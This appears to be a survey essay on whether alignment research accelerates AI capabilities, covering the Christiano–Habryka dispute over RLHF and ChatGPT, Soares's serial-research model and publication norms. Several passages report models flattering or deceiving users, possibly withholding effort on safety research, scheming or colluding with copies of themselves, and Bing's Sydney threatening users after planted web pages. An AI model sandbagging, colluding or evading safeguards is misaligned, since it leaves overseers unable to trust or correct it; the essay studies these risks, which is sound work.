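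Something similar may have happened with decision theory. Researchers writing test questions on the subject sometimes saw older Claude models reason that an action was better "because 0>1", a kind of mistake one of them couldn't remember seeing from those models elsewhere. The models could do arithmetic but apparently failed to use it on an unfamiliar subject. A few examples might be enough to get them to use it there, which would greatly improve their decision theory without improving their arithmetic in general. In the same way, InstructGPT's training mostly made it use abilities that GPT-3 already had.

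Defenders also offer an analogy. Suppose one of the few remaining speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, wants AI models to debate ethics in it. The speaker can make a model much better at debating in Ainu by teaching it the language, but the model will be no better at debating in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily. So improving a skill that overlaps with a general ability doesn't have to improve the general ability. The analogy establishes that logical point, but it depends on a language being separable from what people say in it. It can't settle whether good judgement about philosophical arguments is separable from good judgement about research ideas, which is what the two sides disagree about.

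### What evidence would settle it?

One opponent has said they would be persuaded by a case in which somebody improved a narrow ability in a language model using a method with no general mechanism that others could use elsewhere. Defenders respond by distinguishing new techniques from new data. They agree that techniques tend to work in many areas, but mostly don't plan to invent any. They suggest recording philosophers' discussions, building tests, or writing prompts and grading instructions to adapt an existing method, in which a model grades answers, to philosophy.

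Researchers could test part of this by training one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then giving both a conceptual reasoning test and a set of AI research tasks. If the first copy gained 10 points on conceptual reasoning but did no better than the second on AI research, that would be good evidence for the defenders. If it also did better on AI research, the opponents' fear would be justified, and a larger gain would be more reason to worry.

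The experiment would not address the opponents' other concern, that companies could copy the training method. An AI company could record its own researchers arguing about architectures and train on that. But it could think of this without help from philosophers, and defenders argue that companies would find most such gains themselves. Opponents see a tension because defenders seem to believe that the work is easy, that it overlaps with capability and that companies have already taken the easy gains. Defenders say all three can be true if the overlap is partial. Models may still have many easy improvements to make in philosophy because it uses some skills that training on mathematics doesn't reward.

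The case for separating the two skills is stronger in areas that have no objectively correct answer, as many philosophers believe of ethics. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that good philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be partly specific to humans. A model that learned to reason about ethics as thoughtful people do would have learned something about people, which seems unlikely to help it predict the result of a training run.

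### Is skill the bottleneck, or trust?

Some opponents would reject the proposal even if it had no effect on AI research. Handing over alignment research requires an AI system that is good at the work and can be trusted to do it honestly. They argue that ordinary progress will probably produce the skill, but that trustworthiness is much less certain because models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them. If so, work on honesty or test awareness would help the plan at least as much as better philosophy would, with less risk of speeding up AI.

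Greenblatt and Stastny consider avoiding schemers a large part of the difficulty, but most of their post assumes that somebody else has dealt with it. How much that leaves out depends partly on how well aligned models are now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. If that is right, there may be a period in which better reasoning makes models more useful for alignment, because their usefulness isn't yet limited by how far we can trust them. Defenders say this is already happening. One finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1, and attributes that to ordinary capability work. Evidence that models were withholding effort on safety research, or quietly steering its conclusions, would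 undermine this reply, because a more skilled model would then do more damage.

The newest objection reverses the dual-use worry. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. In williawa's view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, but they reason too poorly about such questions to turn their misaligned tendencies into a consistent plan. Better conceptual reasoning could remove that protection sooner, leaving developers less time to use AI systems safely on narrower tasks. The decision-theory test might even measure the skills in question, since a model that reasons well about dealing with copies of itself would also be better at colluding with them.

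The objection that conceptual reasoning could help models scheme depends on that skill being separate from general capabilities. williawa calls conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", which is close to what the defenders believe and the opposite of what the first group of opponents fears. So a finding that philosophy data does nothing for AI research would answer the first group's objection but not this one. The defenders williawa quotes agree that scheming is a much more important risk than faster AI progress, but they expect conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helps scheming. Researchers could look for evidence that it helps scheming by training a slightly misaligned model on philosophical arguments and checking whether it cheats more, hides its cheating better or pursues the same aim more consistently across conversations.

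## How much does alignment research speed up AI progress?

Researchers who accept that some alignment work makes models more capable still disagree about whether the gain is large enough to worry about. That depends on the work's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If other people would have invented a method eighteen months later, its inventors brought progress forward by at most eighteen months, and by less if developers had little use for the method in the meantime. The most detailed arguments have been about RLHF, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

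### The dispute over ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it on people's judgements of what it does. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so few were interested in the harder problems that would appear once it worked. Christiano wanted a working version so that people could study those problems and build more ambitious methods on it, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

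He guessed, very roughly, that between 2017 and 2020 his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the true effect was far larger. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. To reach that figure, he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and assumed that it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of that.

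Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but more or less accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, because it is only 2% to 5% of such a large total. Another commenter doubted the total, calculating that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, paying salaries of $300,000 and spending twice that per person on equipment, each would need about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees working on AI.

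Agreement about the money did not settle how long the delay was. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed much more directly at human-level AI than most AI spending, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that the race had a very large effect.

| Who | What | Time by which it brought powerful AI closer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
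| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 week if it lasts one year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. All of these figures are guesses, but the ranges for ChatGPT are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka also worried about two huge companies joining the race, because he trusted them less than the existing AI labs and expected them to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought the companies might welcome rules that burdened their smaller rivals.

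### What would have happened without RLHF?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon somebody else would have used RLHF. Christiano was sure that people would have adopted it once it mattered commercially. He expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT and who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Anthropic, the only other company with an RLHF system, had many former OpenAI staff, so nobody could point to a team that had reached RLHF independently. That isn't strong evidence that none would have.

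If other people would soon have done the work anyway, doing it first helps alignment less and also does less harm. Christiano accepted this but said that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. He also conceded that the follow-up methods he had hoped for worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so alignment researchers could have waited for RLHF and spent the time on something else.

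Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether supervised tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, would have been enough. OpenAI trained one GPT-3 successor, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and used RLHF for the next, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest, and that a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have been about as successful. In the earlier InstructGPT tests, raters clearly preferred RLHF to supervised tuning alone. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

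Christiano thought most of ChatGPT's impact came from how OpenAI released it. It was free, open to anyone and simple to use, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He expected that without ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 would have made people notice a few months later. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting any attention.

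In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known to users as Sydney, that threatened and insulted people. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in training a chatbot without RLHF. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had used the best available alternative, and Habryka judged that the result was not a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot, both trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

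The Bing case drew attention to a weakness in the earlier comparisons, which mostly measured the quality of answers to ordinary questions. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares at least as much about the worst answers that hostile users can get from it. RLHF may have improved average answers only modestly but the worst answers much more. The Bing case doesn't settle how much RLHF added, though, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how it had trained the model.

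### When a few weeks would matter

Whether eight weeks is a lot depends on what people would do with them. Nate Soares of MIRI addressed this in a reply to researchers who say that their work advances capability but advances alignment more. He described a simplified model in which aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years split into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them all in five years.
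- 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on them side by side, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

If human-level AI is 26 years away, the pieces that need 25 years can be finished with one year to spare. Suppose a research project completes all 900 person-years of the first kind of work but also makes AI arrive two years sooner. The project has done 90% of the work, measured in person-years, but only 24 years remain for the pieces that need 25, so alignment fails.

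Soares's examples of work that can't be hurried are theories such as general relativity, where one person may need years to rebuild the basic concepts. He thinks fields often have to wait for a new generation that has learned the old framework well enough to replace it. Studying how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people. Most published alignment research is of this kind, so Soares thinks much of it uses up time needed for the work that can't be hurried.

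Allowing for uncertainty about when AI arrives makes the model less abrupt. Suppose the date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 15 and 35 years from now. The 25-year pieces then have a 50% chance of being finished, and each year of speed-up lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would lower it by about 1.5 points, Christiano's upper figure of 4 weeks by about 0.4, and his few days by about 0.05. These numbers are small, but a 1.5-point rise in the chance of catastrophe is a large harm for a research result to do unless it also lowers the risk by more.

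The harm from speeding up AI depends on whether some alignment work really takes 25 years. If powerful AI is five years away, nobody will finish that work, and losing a month changes nothing. The lost time would then matter only for shorter, more practical work that can't be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways of checking who is training what. Speeding up AI also produces AIs that are better at research sooner, and they could do some alignment work in the time that remains. An opponent of improving models for alignment research replied in 2026 that people who work with legislators wouldn't get bills passed much faster if they already had the AI models of six months later.

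Christiano disagrees with Soares about when time for safety research is most valuable. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. A delay today would therefore gain little if progress sped up later, as he expected. He argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what models could do and invested less, then caught up abruptly once they realised, cancelling most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF. Soares expects only a handful of years between the first such systems and disaster, too few for any piece of research that takes 25 years.

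### What a small field can add

In a discussion with Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about speeding up capability, they would accelerate AI progress by less than 1%. He thought an extra tenth working directly on capability would add only perhaps 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and depend on computing power.

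A more recent formula gives a similar result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With 10% more labour and the same computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.1^0.55, or about 5%. If the extra labour comes from safety researchers who contribute a third as much to capability as people working on it directly, it counts as 3.3% more labour and speeds up progress by about 1.8%. These estimates cover only software progress. The effect on AI progress as a whole would be smaller, and closer to Christiano's figure, because some of that progress comes from building more computers. Labour in the formula also includes the work of AI systems, so a safety team's share of it now depends on how many AI agents the team can run as well as how many people it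 has.

Individual researchers can differ widely from these averages. Christiano guessed that a tenth of all researchers would add less than 1%, but that he alone had added a few tenths of a percent. Both guesses can be right only if a few researchers at the right company at the right time have far more effect than the rest. The same estimate therefore can't apply to both an alignment researcher at a university and one on a leading company's post-training team.

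Christiano thinks AI researchers persistently prefer clever ideas to spending money on larger models, and that people concerned about safety, especially those who helped train GPT-3, corrected this mistake sooner than others would have. They did so deliberately, expecting a large advance in capability. If he is right, the safety community's biggest acceleration of AI progress came from scaling up models and had little to do with alignment research.

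In 2026, a defender of training models on conceptual reasoning argued that outsiders can now do even less to speed up general progress. AI companies already work so hard on abilities such as coding and AI research that an outside group would struggle to add much, and the companies would probably soon think of anything generally useful that it found. The defender thinks the prospect of wasted work is a better reason for alignment researchers to avoid this area than the risk of speeding up AI. By the same reasoning, outsiders could do harm if they accidentally made models better at finding flaws in the safeguards that contain them. Nobody is trying to improve that ability, so even a small group could have a large effect. Open models may be another exception, because they are easier to improve than the best commercial ones.

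*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the claim that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same. It says that the downsides are much larger than they seem, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify advancing capabilities. Another problem with the claim is that every company can make it at the same time. If five companies each decide that holding back is pointless because the other four won't, all five go ahead, and each can truthfully say that its own decision changed little.

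### Methods that developers want to use

Hendrycks and Christiano drew opposite lessons from the overlap. Hendrycks wants researchers to aim for no measurable gain in general capability. He accepts that what ultimately matters is how much safety a project adds relative to capability, but thinks researchers are too uncertain, and too inclined to favour their own projects, to judge this well. A comment on Soares's post similarly argues that the reasoning is so loose that people can reach any conclusion, and that most conclude their current work is good.

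Christiano proposed weighing the two effects directly:

value = safety progress − X · speed-up

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of speed-up. He would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of speed-up than 1 unit of safety and no speed-up. The formula values the first at 10 − X and the second at 1, so his preference holds whenever X is below 9. Soares's model implies that X can be enormous when there is hardly any time to spare. Hendrycks's rule works best for someone who has no idea what X is.

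Supporters of a negative alignment tax count the capability gain as an advantage. If five companies use a method that makes models safer but 5% worse, any one of them can gain 5% on the others by dropping it, which puts pressure on the rest to drop it too. Even companies that care little about safety will adopt a method that makes models safer and 5% better, without any law or agreement. This partly answers a sceptic on the EA Forum who wondered why every company and country would use alignment techniques merely because researchers had invented them. Christiano compared avoiding useful alignment work to blocking a simpler tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

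The history of step grading shows a limit to this argument. Developers kept grading each step of a model's reasoning but replaced human approval with automatic estimates, which removed much of the safety case. Companies adopt whichever parts of a method are profitable, so they adopt the safety benefit only if they can't get the capability gain without it.

### Should alignment researchers publish?

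Alignment researchers have more control over what they publish than over what companies do with it. The question of what to publish became pressing for interpretability after Fu and colleagues cited published work on induction heads in designing H3. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case, based on how much a finding helps alignment and how easily others could use it to improve models. They suggested sharing the riskier findings with a small group of trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

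Soares has supported interpretability research for years but argued, also in 2023, that researchers should stop publishing it openly if they come to understand models well enough to advance the frontier. He acknowledged that secrecy slows research, and suggested that researchers at different organisations form a network, sharing findings freely with each other and promising not to use them to improve models. The network would keep some of the outside feedback that MIRI lost through its stricter secrecy, but it would depend on every member keeping the promise, including those who later change jobs.

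Barez and colleagues defended open publication in 2026. It lets outsiders check whether an interpretability method works, which matters a good deal because the field's tools often fail. It also spreads alignment methods to developers who would never join a private network. The case for withholding a finding holds only if the finding is useful for capability and others are unlikely to discover it soon, and interpretability has so far produced few findings that might meet both conditions.

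Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, and this can hide evidence about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers." METR disclosed which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still have to trust its judgement about how much AI was speeding up the research.

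OpenAI made the opposite choice in November 2026, when it published how well its models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Publishing a new training method would have been a harder decision, because competitors could copy the method but can't copy a score.

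### Are ideas now more costly to share?

Anthropic responded with its own figures in December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That limit is roughly 300 times what GPT-3's pretraining took, but less than most outsiders had assumed.

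This could make ideas more dangerous to publish. Some proposals for an international agreement would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, assuming that only large computing centres could use them dangerously and that inspectors would monitor those centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Kaplan's figures undermine this assumption, since smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

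Each idea may also be worth less time than it used to be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Suppose an alignment finding lets developers get the same result with 5% more efficiency. At that pace, they would have gained as much from ordinary progress in

ln(1.05) / ln(6) ≈ 0.027 years, or about 10 days.

If efficiency only doubled each year, the same finding would save about 26 days. Hyena's 20% saving in operations would have saved about six weeks at the sixfold pace, but it did not carry over to the largest models. Algorithms matter more when they are improving quickly, but an improvement of a fixed size then saves less time.

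The effect of publishing a finding also depends on who reads it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses specialised sub-networks multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Publishing such a method helps the leading companies most, and they are also the most likely to find it themselves. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a small developer with a good idea may not be able to test it properly.

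None of these figures separates alignment findings from the rest, but a study of where gains come from suggests which findings deserve the most care. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better recipes, including new architectures, made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used about ten million times fewer operations than a run of 10²⁶, so the balance may differ at the frontier. If it holds, methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data could speed up AI more than findings like induction heads, which influenced architecture.

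Post-training may matter even more. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models (range 35% to 75%), mainly because of better post-training. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for commercial models. If it does, an agreement that capped how well pretrained models may predict text would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Under such an agreement, developers would put more effort into post-training, where they also do much of their alignment work. An alignment finding that improved post-training would then be worth more to them than it is today.
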